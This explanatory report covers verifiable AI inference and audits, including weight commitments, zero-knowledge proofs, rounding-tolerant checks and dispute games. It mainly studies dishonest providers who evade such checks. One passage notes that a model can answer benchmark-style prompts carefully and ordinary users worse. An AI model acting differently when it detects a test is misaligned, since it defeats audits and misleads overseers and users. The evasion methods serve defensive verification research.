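Proving every answer is still too expensive for most services, but an audit needs only a few thousand proofs. If each question and answer fit in 4,096 tokens, Sable could prove a 32-billion-parameter model's answers to all 1,319 GSM8K questions in about 34 hours on one GPU, for about $85. The score is useful to customers only if the model that answers their questions is the one that was tested.

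### From the audit to the deployed model

A commitment can connect the two in four steps:

1. The provider commits to the model and registers the commitment with an independent party.
2. The auditor chooses the tests, and the provider answers them with proofs against that commitment.
3. The auditor publishes the results, the tests' description and the commitment.
4. The provider proves later answers, or a random sample of them, against the same commitment. Clients take the commitment from the auditor or the register.

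Each omission leaves the provider a different way to cheat.

| What is missing | What a dishonest provider can do |
|---|---|
| A commitment before the tests | Train or choose a model after seeing the questions |
| Proofs of the test answers | Have a better model, or a person, answer the questions |
| The commitment in the published results | Attach the results to another model |
| Proofs of later answers | Switch to a cheaper model after the audit |
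| An independent source for the commitment | Give the auditor one commitment and clients another |

An auditor who is allowed to see the weights can run the tests without proofs and compute the commitment directly. Step 4 still needs proofs, because clients don't have the weights.

In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS*, Tobin South, Alexander Camuto and colleagues reduce the computation needed for step 4 by having the provider produce proofs only when clients challenge answers. The provider answers at once and keeps the data needed to make a proof later. If a client challenges the answer, the provider must prove that the audited weights produced it. Each challenge covers only one answer, so clients need to challenge some answers at random as well as those they doubt. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) similarly recommends full zero-knowledge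 proofs for audits on demand, and sampling or trusted hardware for high-volume services.

A commitment to a model's weights is not by itself evidence of the model's quality or size. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that a provider can fill a large architecture with weights that make it compute only what a small model would, and still produce valid proofs.

### File hashes, Merkle roots and hiding commitments

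The simplest commitment is a hash of the weight file. Anyone with the file can recompute it, but an inference proof would also have to prove the hashing of the whole model to show that it used the same weights. Solberg measured 2.8 microseconds to prove one step of the hash function BLAKE3, which processes 64 bytes per step. At that rate, hashing 32 billion one-byte weights would add about 23 minutes to every proof, while Sable's entire proof for 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds.

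A Merkle root lets a verifier check parts of the file. Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts models on trusted hardware, uses this method to protect weights on disk. The machine checks every block it reads against the root, as Android phones have done with their system software since 2013. This establishes which weights the machine loaded, but assurance that an answer came from those weights still depends on the hardware.

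Sable builds its Merkle tree over an encoded form of the weights, so that the root also serves as a polynomial commitment. Sable's verifier needs a second digest, which covers the scales, rounding shifts and lookup tables. Solberg warns that a server that supplies this digest can choose the tables. It could then, for example, replace the exponential table in softmax and change the model's behaviour without changing any weight.

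A hiding commitment is computed with secret random values, so an outsider who has the weights cannot recompute it without them. The commitment therefore does not reveal whether a supposedly proprietary model is a copy of a public one. A plain root, computed without random values, would reveal a copy to anyone who compared it with the roots of public models.

| | File hash | Plain Merkle root, as in Sable | Hiding polynomial commitment, as in FlashProve |
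|---|---|---|---|
| Who can recompute it | Anyone with the file | Anyone with the file and the quantization program | Only someone who also has the secret random values |
| What an inference proof must do | Hash all the weights again | Open the encoded weights at random positions | Open them with random values that hide the weights |
| Limit for closed models | The cost of hashing | About 19,000 proofs reveal the weights | At most 688,127 batches |

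### Commitments that wear out

The limits in the last row come from the error-correcting code. In the earlier example, the code turned the row of weights (5, 6) into four values of the polynomial 5 + 6X, and any two of these values determine both weights. Each proof reveals some encoded values, so a client who collects enough proofs can solve for the weights.

In Sable, a column of 2^23 weights becomes 2^24 encoded values, and any half of them determine the column. The values sit in 2^22 groups of four, and each proof opens 153 random groups. After T proofs, a client has seen an expected fraction of

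1 − e^(−153T/2^22)

of the groups. This reaches one half at T ≈ 19,000. A provider that proved one answer in 1,000 would reach that point after 19 million answers.

A hiding commitment delays this by adding random terms to the polynomial. With one such term, the polynomial becomes 5 + 6X + rX², where r is random and secret. A single value at a nonzero point then reveals nothing about the row, but three values determine it. The provider must stop using the commitment before clients have seen more values than the random terms can hide. This probably explains FlashProve's limit, which Solberg gives as 688,127 batches. At 24 requests per batch, that is about 16.5 million requests, close to the roughly 16 million that Pogorelec reports.

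One GPU would need almost five years to make that many proofs, but 1,000 GPUs would need less than two days. Computing a new commitment takes only 39 minutes. The harder problem is that the new commitment looks unrelated to the old one. Unless the provider proves that both contain the same weights, or an auditor checks, the provider could use any renewal to change the model.

FlashProve-Next attempts to remove the limit. The provider commits to the encoded weights once. When a later proof uses some of the encoded values, the provider includes them and their Merkle paths in the secret witness and checks them inside the proof. Clients learn which positions the proof used, but not the values there. Song proves that in this design, the bound on what clients can learn does not grow with the number of openings.

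Setting up the system takes a lot of time and storage. The provider must first prove that it encoded the weights correctly, which took about an hour on a consumer GPU for Qwen3-0.6B, a 0.6-billion-parameter model. If the time grew in proportion to size, a 400-billion-parameter model would need about four weeks on the same GPU. The encoded weights take up 32 to 64 bytes per parameter, or 13 to 26 TB for a model of that size. Song has not yet completed the zero-knowledge proof for the system's newer and faster prover.

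FlashProve-Next also ties answers to the audited model more loosely than Sable does. It checks only a sample, so its default settings allow a provider to skip just under half of the computational work or substitute just under half of the tokens. Lowering both thresholds from 50% to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the work of proving by 6.6.

### Updates, fine-tunes, prompts and routing

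Any change to the weights changes the commitment, so a client can see that the provider has updated the model but not how much its behaviour has changed. The old audit does not cover the new version, so the auditor has to repeat the tests.

The same problem arises with fine-tuned models, and one provider may host thousands of them. Many consist of a base model and a small adapter, which adds the product of two thin matrices to each large weight matrix. For a matrix of 5,120 × 27,648 weights, an adapter of rank 16 has 524,288 numbers, about 1/270 as many as the matrix. A provider could therefore save computation by committing to the base model once and to each adapter separately. But even a small adapter can change how a model behaves, so an audit of the base model does not cover the combined model.

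Hidden prompts can also change a model's behaviour without changing the weights. A provider could use a cautious system prompt during a safety test and a different one afterwards. Sable prevents this by showing the client the whole prompt. In FlashProve-Next, the hidden prompt and the sampling rule are in a separate part of the commitment, so the provider can change them without committing to the weights again. The current version still repeats the initial proof after such a change. Clients can see that something in the configuration changed, but an auditor would have to read the new prompt or ask for a proof that only an agreed field, such as the date, is different.

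Some services route each request to one of several models. According to Razzaq, Anthropic lists enforcing the use of approved models among the possible uses of FlashProve. A verifier could do this by comparing the commitment in each proof with a list of approved commitments. If the provider wants to hide which model it used, it could put the approved commitments in a Merkle tree and prove that the tree contains the commitment to that model. The client would then know only that some approved model answered, so a client who paid for the best model on the list could still get the cheapest.

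When a provider uses a router to choose which model answers each question, the auditor has to test the router and the models together, and the commitment has to include the router. The system's accuracy depends on the router's choices as well as on the models. Suppose that two models score 90% and 80% on a test and never fail the same question. If a router picked a model that gets the question wrong whenever there was one, the system would score 70%, lower than either model alone. A provider has no reason to route this way on purpose, but a router that picks models by cost could also do worse than their separate scores suggest.

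Other models may contribute to a reply, for example by summarising the hidden reasoning or filtering the request. Song leaves these models out of the proof and suggests a separate commitment for each.

### Accuracy proofs

An accuracy proof shows that the committed model answers at least k of N test questions correctly. Liu and colleagues included such a proof in zkCNN in 2021, for a secret image classifier and a public set of labelled images. The prover proves each prediction and then counts the matches with the labels, which takes almost no computation by comparison. zkCNN takes 88.3 seconds to prove one VGG16 prediction, so separate proofs for 10,000 test images would take about ten days. The later system VerfCNN, at 12.6 seconds per prediction, would need about 35 hours.

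South and colleagues extended the idea to any model that the compiler EZKL supports. Every proof contains a hash of the weights, so a reader can check that the same model produced all the test answers and compare the hash with those in later proofs. The table lists the resources needed for a single inference. The proving key is a file that the prover must hold in memory.

| Model | Parameters | Proving time | Proving key |
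|---|---|---|---|
| Simple fully connected network | 3,600 | 0.3 s | 14 MB |
| Small convolutional network | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 390 MB |
| LSTM, an older kind of language model | 29,000 | 35 s | 4.1 GB |
| Image generator (decoder only) | 1,065,000 | 142 s | 16 GB |
| nanoGPT, a small transformer | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 219 GB |

Verification takes at most 2.7 seconds for each model. Proving time depends more on the number of operations than on the number of parameters, so nanoGPT takes almost 20 times as long as the larger image generator. NanoGPT also needs a proof for every token, so proving a 100-token answer would take more than three days without parallel machines.

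Newer provers have made such tests feasible for large models. FlashProve's default policy checks only one token, which is enough for multiple-choice questions like the roughly 14,000 in MMLU. If every prompt fits in 1,024 tokens, one H100 could prove a 400-billion-parameter model's answers to all of them in about 36 hours. The auditor would need about 66 hours on 24 processor threads to check the proofs one after another, and the proofs would fill 263 GB.

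The provider must also decide how much of the test to reveal. The simplest method is to publish all the proofs with the model's outputs. Others can then compute any measure from the outputs, but they can also use them to train a copy of the model. South and colleagues describe an alternative in which a further proof combines the results and reveals only the final score. This protects the provider but can hide serious failures. A face-recognition system that is right on 891 of 900 faces from one group and 59 of 100 from another has an overall accuracy of 95%. A valid proof of that overall figure would not reveal the 59% accuracy on the second group.

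ZkAudit, which Waiwitlikhit and colleagues describe in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), covers more than accuracy. It has two parts:

1. The provider commits to every training example and to the final weights, and proves that training on this data produced these weights.
2. The auditor sends a function F of the data and the weights. The provider returns its value with a proof that it computed F on the committed data and weights.

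The function F could be the model's accuracy on a test set, or a count of training examples that match a copyrighted work. The auditor learns the model's architecture and the value of F, but nothing else about the weights or data. The choice of F needs limits, because an auditor who could ask for any function could ask for one weight at a time and eventually copy the model.

### Fairness proofs

Fairness proofs use the same commitments but prove a different property. Demographic parity, a common measure of group fairness, compares how often a model approves applicants from two groups. If it approves 300 of 500 applicants from one group and 285 of 500 from the other, the gap is 3 percentage points. Once the provider has proved the 1,000 decisions, proving the gap adds only two counts and a subtraction. At 0.3 seconds per decision, the proving time for the smallest neural network in the table,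 the whole proof would take about five minutes.

Three systems prove different properties:

- Confidential-PROFITT covers decision trees, which classify a case through a series of simple questions. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), it proves that the provider trained a tree under fairness constraints, and it keeps both the tree and the training data secret.
- FairProof concerns the treatment of one person by a neural network. Its certificate gives a distance around that person's data within which changing a protected attribute, such as sex, cannot change the decision. It has to cover a whole region of possible inputs, so it takes more work than proving one decision, and each person needs a separate certificate.
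- OATH proves group fairness for a classifier in use. The provider commits to its answers as it gives them, and an auditor later checks a random sample. OATH can use any suitable inference proof, so the size of model it can handle depends largely on that proof.

A group-fairness proof holds only for the people in the data. Suppose a bank's model approves 80% of applicants with high incomes and 20% of those with low incomes, whatever their group. On a test set where half of each group has a high income, it approves 50% of each group, so the gap is zero. If 70% of the bank's actual applicants from one group have high incomes, and 30% from the other, it approves 62% and 38%, a gap of 24 points. The model is the same and the proof is still valid. OATH avoids this mismatch by using real decisions, but only for the period those decisions cover.

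FairProof's certificates do not depend on the mix of applicants. But they apply only near the inputs they cover, so a model can pass while relying on something that correlates with the protected attribute, such as an address. If two applicants differ in both sex and address, the difference in address may put them too far apart for the certificate to apply.

The result also depends on the chosen fairness measure. Suppose that 50 of 100 applicants in one group would repay a loan, and 30 of 100 in another. A model that predicted every case correctly would have equal error rates of zero in both groups, but would miss demographic parity by 20 percentage points. A provider could choose whichever measure its model passes, and the proof would still be correct. A regulator or an auditor therefore has to set the measure and the permitted gap before the test.

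### Gaming an audit

A provider that knows the test questions can train on them. If a model normally answers 60% of such questions correctly, and the provider trains it to memorise the answers to 800 of a test's 1,000 questions, it will score about 92%. A proof of that score is valid because the committed weights do produce those answers.

The best defence is to choose the questions after the provider has committed to the weights, because the provider can then no longer change the weights without changing the commitment. The auditor could write new questions or draw them at random from a pool too large to memorise. On 1,000 fresh questions, the same model would score about 60%, give or take 3 points.

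Secrecy alone gives less protection, because the provider must see the questions to produce the answers and proofs. The test is therefore secret only until its first use, and the auditor needs new questions for the next version of the model. An auditor with access to the weights could avoid this by running the test on its own machines.

The provider could instead keep its own test secret and publish a hash of it. South and colleagues note that a score on such a test carries no information on its own. The test might consist of one easy question repeated 1,000 times. Further proofs about the test set could help, for example by showing that all the questions are different. A fixed secret test can also help compare two versions of a model, as long as the provider did not train either version on it.

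A provider can also run many audits and publish only the best result. If a model's true accuracy is 88%, its score on a test of 1,319 questions has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. If the provider ran 20 independent tests of this size, the highest score would on average be about 1.7 points above the true accuracy. Committing to many similar models and advertising the one that scored best inflates the published score in the same way. A public register of all commitments and all tests, including unfavourable ones, would expose both practices.

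Fresh questions do not help if the model behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test. The same weights can give careful answers to questions in the format of a known benchmark and worse answers to ordinary users. Auditors could reduce this problem by sampling requests the service has already answered, using the Merkle tree of requests and replies described earlier. But someone would still have to judge whether the sampled replies were correct, so users would have to accept an auditor reading some of their conversations.

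## Floating-point nondeterminism and checks that tolerate rounding

An auditor who has the weights can check a reply by rerunning the model, which takes less computation than generating a proof, but the results may not match exactly even when the provider ran the model honestly.

### Why honest runs differ

The result of a floating-point sum depends on the order in which the computer adds the terms. A 32-bit floating-point number keeps 24 significant binary digits, so near 10^8 the available numbers are 8 apart. Adding 1 to 10^8 therefore gives 10^8, so (10^8 + 1) − 10^8 is 0, while (10^8 − 10^8) + 1 is 1.

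Each entry of a matrix product in a language model is a sum of thousands of terms. Kernels, the small programs that run such operations on a GPU, split a long sum into pieces, add up each piece and combine the results. Different kernels and chips split the sum differently.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) argues that results differ between runs mainly because of changes in the batch size, the number of requests that the server processes together. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the batch size affects how the kernels split their sums. It depends on how busy the service is, so a user cannot predict or control it. Many people instead attribute the differences to the GPU's many cores, which may finish in a different order each time, but a matrix product repeated on the same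 data on one GPU gives identical bits every time. Thinking Machines Lab's main finding, quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2025), applies equally to CPUs and to TPUs, Google's AI chips.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) notes that in a mixture-of-experts model, the other requests in a batch can affect which experts process a token.

Tiny rounding differences can change which of two tokens with almost equal scores the model picks, and the rest of the reply then depends on that different token. Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times through Qwen3-235B with greedy decoding and got 80 different replies.

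### Exact agreement or a tolerance

An integer model avoids the problem but is less accurate, as described earlier. Thinking Machines Lab instead kept floating point and fixed the order of addition, using batch-invariant kernels that split each sum the same way whatever the batch size. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a vendor's summary of the work, gives a match rate of 100% with these kernels and a slowdown of about 34%.

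With such kernels, a verifier can rerun the model once and check for exact equality if the provider uses the same software and type of chip. But many services use several types of GPU and their own kernels. Operations that give identical results on different chips exist, but they slow inference further.

The remaining option is to rerun the model and accept small differences. The rerun is faster than the original generation because the verifier can put the finished text through the model in a single pass. Karvonen and colleagues say that such a pass often processes tokens 3 to 5 times as fast as generation, while *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of up to 100 times.

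TOPLOC compares a model's activations, and Token-DiFR, the main method from Karvonen and colleagues, compares its tokens. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that checks a few random steps of the computation without rerunning the model.

| Method | What the verifier must hold | Extra cost to the provider | Cost of a check | Assumption in place of cryptographic soundness |
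|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | The weights and the full prompt | 258 bytes per 32 tokens | One pass through the model | Nobody can produce matching activations without running the real model |
| Token-DiFR | The weights, the full prompt, the sampling settings and the random seed | None | One pass through the model | Cheating changes the tokens more than honest differences in hardware do |
| Anchuri and colleagues' protocol | The prompt and a commitment to the weights | 5.8 ms to commit, 3.4 MB per proof | 12.44 ms | Models with different outputs also differ in most of their activations |

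### TOPLOC

Rounding mostly affects small activations, which often arise when two larger numbers almost cancel. Ong and colleagues therefore check only the largest activations. To test this, they compared activations from generation with those from a rerun for 2,000 replies from Llama 3.1 8B. The exponent, the part of a floating-point number that sets its rough size, agreed for 99.2% of the 64 largest activations but only 91.5% of all 4,096.

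The method has four steps:

1. After every 32 new tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest numbers in the last layer's output.
2. It encodes them as a polynomial whose value at each number's position is that number. This saves storing the positions, which would take more space than the numbers themselves.
3. The verifier puts the finished text through the model, finds its own 128 largest numbers and evaluates the polynomial at their positions.
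4. The verifier rejects if more than 90 exponents differ. Where the exponents agree, it compares the remaining digits, and it rejects if their mean difference is above 10 units or their median difference is above 8.

Honest runs stayed well within these limits on every combination of GPUs and attention kernels tested. At least 100 of the 128 exponents agreed, and the mean difference never exceeded 6.3.

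The tests produced no false alarms and missed no cheating, but they covered only large changes: a different model, an added system prompt, or 16-bit arithmetic in place of 32-bit. Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit inference, and Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC's fixed thresholds fail to detect quantization. This is a serious gap because quantization is one of the easiest ways for a provider to save money.

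Karvonen and colleagues' second method, Activation-DiFR, is more sensitive. The provider multiplies its activations by a random matrix, which compresses thousands of numbers to a few while roughly preserving distances. The verifier does the same with its own activations and measures how far apart the results are. The method separated 4-bit from 16-bit models almost perfectly after two tokens and used 25 to 75% less data than earlier methods.

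Neither method checks how the provider chose the text. A provider could write the reply with a small model, run it through the large model once, and send the genuine activations from that pass. This would save money because a single pass through the large model costs less than generating the reply with it. Ong and colleagues also warn that a client could search for prompts with unusually large rounding errors to make an honest provider fail the check.

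### Token-DiFR

Token-DiFR does check the choice of tokens. Most serving programs sample by adding random noise to each token's score and taking the highest total,

ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the score of token i, T is the temperature and gᵢ is the noise. The seed determines the noise, so a verifier who knows the seed can repeat the choice.

Suppose T = 1 and three tokens have scores of 5.0, 4.9 and 2.0 and noise of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1. The totals are 5.3, 5.4 and 2.1, so the verifier expects the second token. If the provider returned the first, the gap between the two tokens' totals is 0.1, which rounding might explain. If it returned the third, the gap is 3.3, which is far too large to be rounding. The verifier caps very large gaps, averages them over many tokens, and compares the average with a threshold from trusted runs.

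Over 98% of tokens match exactly between honest runs, and where they differ there are usually only two or three candidates. This leaves a provider little freedom, as long as it does not choose the seed. Anyone can run the check on open models today with greedy decoding, which needs no seed.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using about a million tokens for each configuration. They measured detection by the AUC, which is 1 when a test separates honest from dishonest samples perfectly and 0.5 when it does no better than guessing. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. It typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change, in which only the attention keys and values were stored in 8 bits.

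The test is weaker if the verifier must allow for several kinds of hardware. For Qwen3-30B-A3B on a mixture of A100 and H200 GPUs, the test could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, although it could when both sides used the same setup. Combining the gaps differently also restored detection.

Someone also has to decide which differences an honest provider may produce. One widely used program for running Qwen3-30B-A3B deviated from the reference about as much as the 8-bit keys and values did. Karvonen and colleagues left that program out of their main baseline, but a customer could reasonably have accepted it.

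Simpler tests are easier to fool. One needs no shared seed and averages how improbable each token is under the claimed model, but a provider can defeat it by adjusting the temperature of a quantized model until the average matches the expected value. Token-DiFR still detected the quantized model after this adjustment. However, Token-DiFR relies on many small deviations adding up, so a provider who altered a single short reply could go undetected.

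### Opening random paths through the computation

Anchuri and colleagues' protocol suits a verifier who cannot run the model. The provider first publishes a Merkle root of the weights. For each request, the parties then do the following:

1. The provider runs the model, puts all the activations in a second Merkle tree, and sends its root with the output.
2. The verifier picks a random number in the output, then one of the numbers that fed into it, and so on back to the input.
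3. For every number on this path, the provider opens its value, all the values that fed into it, and the weights that connect them.
4. The verifier recomputes each number on the path and compares.

Checking isolated activations would work less well than checking a path. Related models have similar early layers, so a check there would often pass even if the output came from the wrong model. A path always includes the late layers, and it ends at the prompt, which the provider cannot change.

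On Llama-2-7B, the provider in the path protocol needs 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the activations, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to make a proof on the same machine. The path protocol's proofs are much larger, at 3.4 MB compared with zkLLM's 183 kB, and reveal the weights along the path.

The assumption about activations held in tests by Anchuri and colleagues. Between Llama-2-7B and its chat version, the mean difference in activations was at least 0.013 in every block and rose to 0.267 in the last. They also tried to forge activations for the chat version by gradient descent and checked about 3.5 million paths, none of which had an average difference below 0.37. A verifier has to accept some difference because of rounding, and whether forgeries pass can depend heavily on the limit it sets. In a similar attack on a toy network with three layers, no forgery passed at a limit of 0.001, but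 all passed at 0.308.

These experiments cover a provider who runs another model or forges activations in one of a few known ways. A provider could also change one number in a layer and compute everything after it correctly. A random path hits that number with probability 1/N, where N is the width of the layer. With N = 4,096, the verifier would need about 2,800 paths for an even chance of detection, or almost 10 GB of proofs if the provider opened each path separately. Anchuri and colleagues leave security against arbitrary cheating on language models as an open problem. They recommend the protocol for repeated audits and for providers who would face penalties if caught.

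### Rounding bounds inside a proof

FlashProve-Next uses cryptographic proofs that tolerate rounding differences. The provider runs its normal floating-point model, records the inputs and outputs of every matrix product and attention step, and commits to this record. Blocks are then chosen at random, and the provider proves in zero knowledge that each block's output is correct to within rounding. The client therefore doesn't need the weights or the hidden prompt.

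The permitted error depends on the numbers in the block. For a sum of products aᵢbᵢ, it is essentially

γ·(|a₁b₁| + |a₂b₂| + …),

where γ depends on the number format and on how the hardware adds. If the products are 1,000 and −999 and γ is 0.001, the bound is about 2, although the exact sum is only 1. A fixed limit of, say, 1% of the result would reject honest runs whenever large terms cancel like this.

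Each check starts from the recorded inputs, so errors from earlier blocks do not accumulate. Song also tried checking whole layers of Qwen3-0.6B, but the bounds became too loose to be useful, typically about 10^88 times the change a layer makes to its input.

On two small models, none of 392,928 honest blocks exceeded its bound. When Song simulated 4-bit and 8-bit versions of the weights, every quantized matrix product exceeded its bound. Whether the bounds hold depends on the server's settings. PyTorch, a common software library for neural networks, keeps some partial sums in 16 bits by default. With that setting, 2,268 of 3,024 results from two types of matrix product exceeded their bounds, by a factor of up to 31. Changing this setting and computing the final scores in 32 bits slowed serving by only 1.2 to 2.7%, but recording the computation adds further overhead.

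A check that tolerates rounding cannot detect skipped computation that changes the result by less than rounding does. Attention gives many earlier tokens almost no weight, so a provider could skip them. For texts of 32,768 tokens on Qwen3-4B, Song estimates that a provider could avoid 33 to 37% of the computation this way, even with an extra check on the attention scores. This is an upper limit because it assumes that the provider knows in advance which tokens to skip.

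### How many blocks to check

Each draw picks a block with probability proportional to the computation it requires. If bad blocks account for half the computation, each draw misses them with probability 1/2, and all 105 draws miss them with probability 2^-105. The draws come from a hash, so a provider can retry in private. Even after 2^64 attempts, its chance of success is at most 2^-41, below Song's target of 2^-40. With 104 draws, this bound would equal the target, leaving no room for the proof's other errors.

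FlashProve-Next draws 105 samples from each of three pools: the computation on the prompt, the computation for the reply, and the choices of tokens. With a single pool, if a provider used a cheaper model for an entire 500-token reply to a 10,000-token prompt, only about 5% of the total computation would be wrong.

The guarantee applies only when at least half of a pool is bad, so it leaves the gap described earlier, in which a provider skips just under half of the work. In practice, if 49% of a pool is bad, all 105 draws miss the bad part with probability only 2^-102. Skipping less work is more feasible. If 10% of a pool is bad, the draws all miss about once in 64,000 attempts, and each new attempt requires little more than changing a random value in the commitment and hashing again. An auditor can prevent these retries by supplying the randomness after the provider has committed. When the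 auditor does this, Song uses 51 draws per pool and a less strict target of 2^-20.

So far, Song has made full proofs only for small models. The first proof with all 315 draws covered 152 tokens on Qwen3-0.6B and took 3,878 seconds on a consumer GPU, about 1,000 times as long as generating the reply. A newer version, with 153 draws and a larger GPU, takes about 570 seconds, roughly 100 times as long as generating the reply. For Qwen3-4B, Song has tested only two draws per pool. If half of one pool were bad, two draws would miss it a quarter of the time.

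## Settling disputes by re-execution, and its use in decentralised networks

A client who cannot rerun a model can pay two providers for the same job and compare the results. If the results differ, someone has to find out which one is wrong, but the client lacks the hardware to repeat the whole job. In 2011, Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum described refereed delegation, in which a referee settles the dispute by running only one step of the program.

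### Twenty rounds for a million steps

Suppose that a program takes a million steps, and that two providers agree on its starting state but report different results. The state is everything in the program's memory, and each provider can commit to it with a Merkle root. The search then goes as follows:

1. The referee asks both providers for the root after step 500,000.
2. If the two roots match, the dispute lies in the second half of the run. If they differ, it lies in the first half.
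3. The referee repeats this with the midpoint of the half in dispute. Since 2^20 is slightly more than a million, one step is left after 20 rounds. The providers agree on the state before this step and disagree on the state after it.
4. The providers open the few memory entries that the step uses, and the referee runs it.

Lying about the midpoints does not help a cheating provider, because every round leaves a stretch of computation where the providers agree on the start but dispute the end. The honest provider has computed that stretch correctly.

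Refereed delegation needs only one honest provider, while a majority vote needs most providers to be honest. *opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) considers ten checkers, each dishonest with probability one half. The probability that at least one is honest is 99.9%, but the probability that a majority are honest is only 38%. This assumes that the checkers act independently, whereas ten checkers in the same data centre could all fail together.

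### Verde

A neural network's state takes up many gigabytes, and a single training step can take a GPU seconds. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapted refereed delegation to computations this large for Gensyn, a company that wants to distribute machine-learning jobs among computers it does not control.

Verde first finds the training step at which two providers diverge. Hashing the state after every step would be slow. For a model with 8 billion parameters, it takes about 15 seconds to hash the weights and the running averages that the training method keeps for them. The providers therefore save a limited number of checkpoints, for example 100. In a run of a million steps, the search has three levels:

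1. Each provider sends the hashes of its 100 checkpoints, which are 10,000 steps apart, and the referee finds the first one that differs.
2. Both providers rerun the 10,000 steps before it and send 100 new hashes, which are 100 steps apart.
3. Both rerun the 100 steps now in dispute and send a hash for each step.

With 100 checkpoints per level, each provider repeats 10,100 steps, or about 1% of the run. Storing 100 copies of the 8-billion-parameter model's weights takes a few terabytes. With 20 checkpoints per level, storage falls to a few hundred gigabytes, but the share of steps repeated rises to just over 5%.

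Verde then narrows the dispute to one operator, such as a matrix product. For every operator in the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight update, the providers record its type, its connections, and hashes of its inputs and outputs. The hash of a checkpoint is the Merkle root of these records, so a provider cannot swap them later. The referee finds the first record that differs and decides between the two versions:

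- If the operators or their connections differ, the referee compares them with the model that the client specified.
- If an input differs, the referee traces it to the starting checkpoint or to an earlier operator. The providers have already agreed on both, so only one version of the input can match.
- If only an output differs, the referee runs the operator.

Running one operator takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

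### Making honest runs match

The search fails if two honest providers get different results because their GPUs add numbers in different orders. Gensyn addresses this with RepOps, a library that makes GPUs always add in the same order. A GPU can still compute the entries of a matrix product in parallel, but it must add up the terms within each entry one after another. The table shows how much longer a job took with RepOps than with the usual software when Arun and colleagues measured it.

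| Model | GPU | Extra time, inference | Extra time, training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66M parameters | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT, 66M parameters | A100 | 84% | 312% |
| Llama-3.1-1B | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama-3.1-1B | A100 | 58% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | A100 | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

On an A100, two runs of Llama-3.1-1B with RepOps take about 3.2 times as much computation as one ordinary run, far below the roughly 90-fold overhead of FlashProve and Sable. But RepOps supports only 32-bit arithmetic on a single GPU, whereas developers train large models mostly in 16-bit formats on thousands of GPUs, so the overhead for such models is unknown.

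*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) lets each GPU add numbers in its own order and removes most of the resulting differences by rounding. The trainer computes in 64-bit precision and rounds to 32 bits after every layer. Two nearly equal values can still round differently if they lie on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. If both parties rounded to whole numbers, for example, the trainer's 2.4999 would become 2 and the auditor's 2.5001 would become 3. The trainer therefore logs that it rounded down, and the auditor rounds down too.

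The auditor must not copy all of the trainer's rounding directions. Suppose values are rounded to the nearest whole number, and the trainer gets 3.0001 where the auditor gets 2.9999. Both should round to 3, but the trainer rounds down to reach it, and an auditor who also rounded down would get 2. The trainer therefore logs a direction only when a value is near a rounding boundary, such as 2.5, and otherwise logs "ignore".

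With this method, training runs matched exactly across three types of GPU. The trainer took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times. The compressed log for GPT-2 took up about 20 MB per training step, so a million steps would need about 20 TB. The auditor had to correct only about 20 values per step, so nearly all of the log is unnecessary, but nobody can yet predict which values will need correcting.

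The log also gives a dishonest trainer a little freedom. If the trainer knows which GPU the auditor uses, it can find the values near a rounding boundary and choose which way to round them. With n such values, it can choose among up to 2^n models. Srivastava and colleagues do not expect this to let a trainer insert a chosen backdoor, because all of these models come from the agreed data and settings. They leave a full analysis to later work.

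A solution that takes less computation is to require the same hardware. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) fixes the GPU type, driver and software for each request. Its matrix kernels run at 95 to 98% of the usual speed. All 10,000 test runs on two H100 machines gave identical outputs, but no outputs matched between an A100 and an H100. The restriction leaves fewer possible checkers, since each needs the right GPU.

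### Results that stand unless challenged

In refereed delegation, at least two providers run every job. Optimistic schemes avoid some of this duplicate work by accepting one provider's result unless somebody challenges it before a deadline. Most of these schemes use a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. A smart contract, which is a program that all these computers run, holds deposits called stakes and acts as the referee.

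In opML, the provider and the checkers put down stakes. The provider posts a result, and a challenge window opens. If a checker's own run gives a different result, the two parties find the step they disagree on, and a smart contract runs it. The loser forfeits its stake. If nobody objects before the window closes, the result becomes final.

A contract can do very little computation. Conway and colleagues estimate that multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 integer matrices would cost more than 3 billion gas, the unit in which the blockchain Ethereum charges for computation, which was far above the limit for a whole block of transactions. opML therefore uses two phases to narrow the dispute to one processor instruction. The parties first find the disputed operator, using GPUs at full speed. They then translate only that operator into instructions for a simple virtual machine and search for the disputed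 instruction. Translating the whole model would not work, because the virtual machine can address only 4 GB of memory and a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model took up 26 GB.

opML needs exact agreement, which it gets from fixed-point arithmetic and slower software versions of floating-point operations. Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, built a dispute game that tolerates rounding instead:

1. Before the service starts, the model's owner runs it on several types of GPU, records how much each operator's outputs differ, and publishes limits three times as large.
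2. A challenger reruns the model. If the result differs from the provider's by more than the limits allow, the provider divides the model into slices and commits to the values between them.
3. The challenger picks the first slice whose outputs exceed the limits. The parties divide it again until one operator is left.
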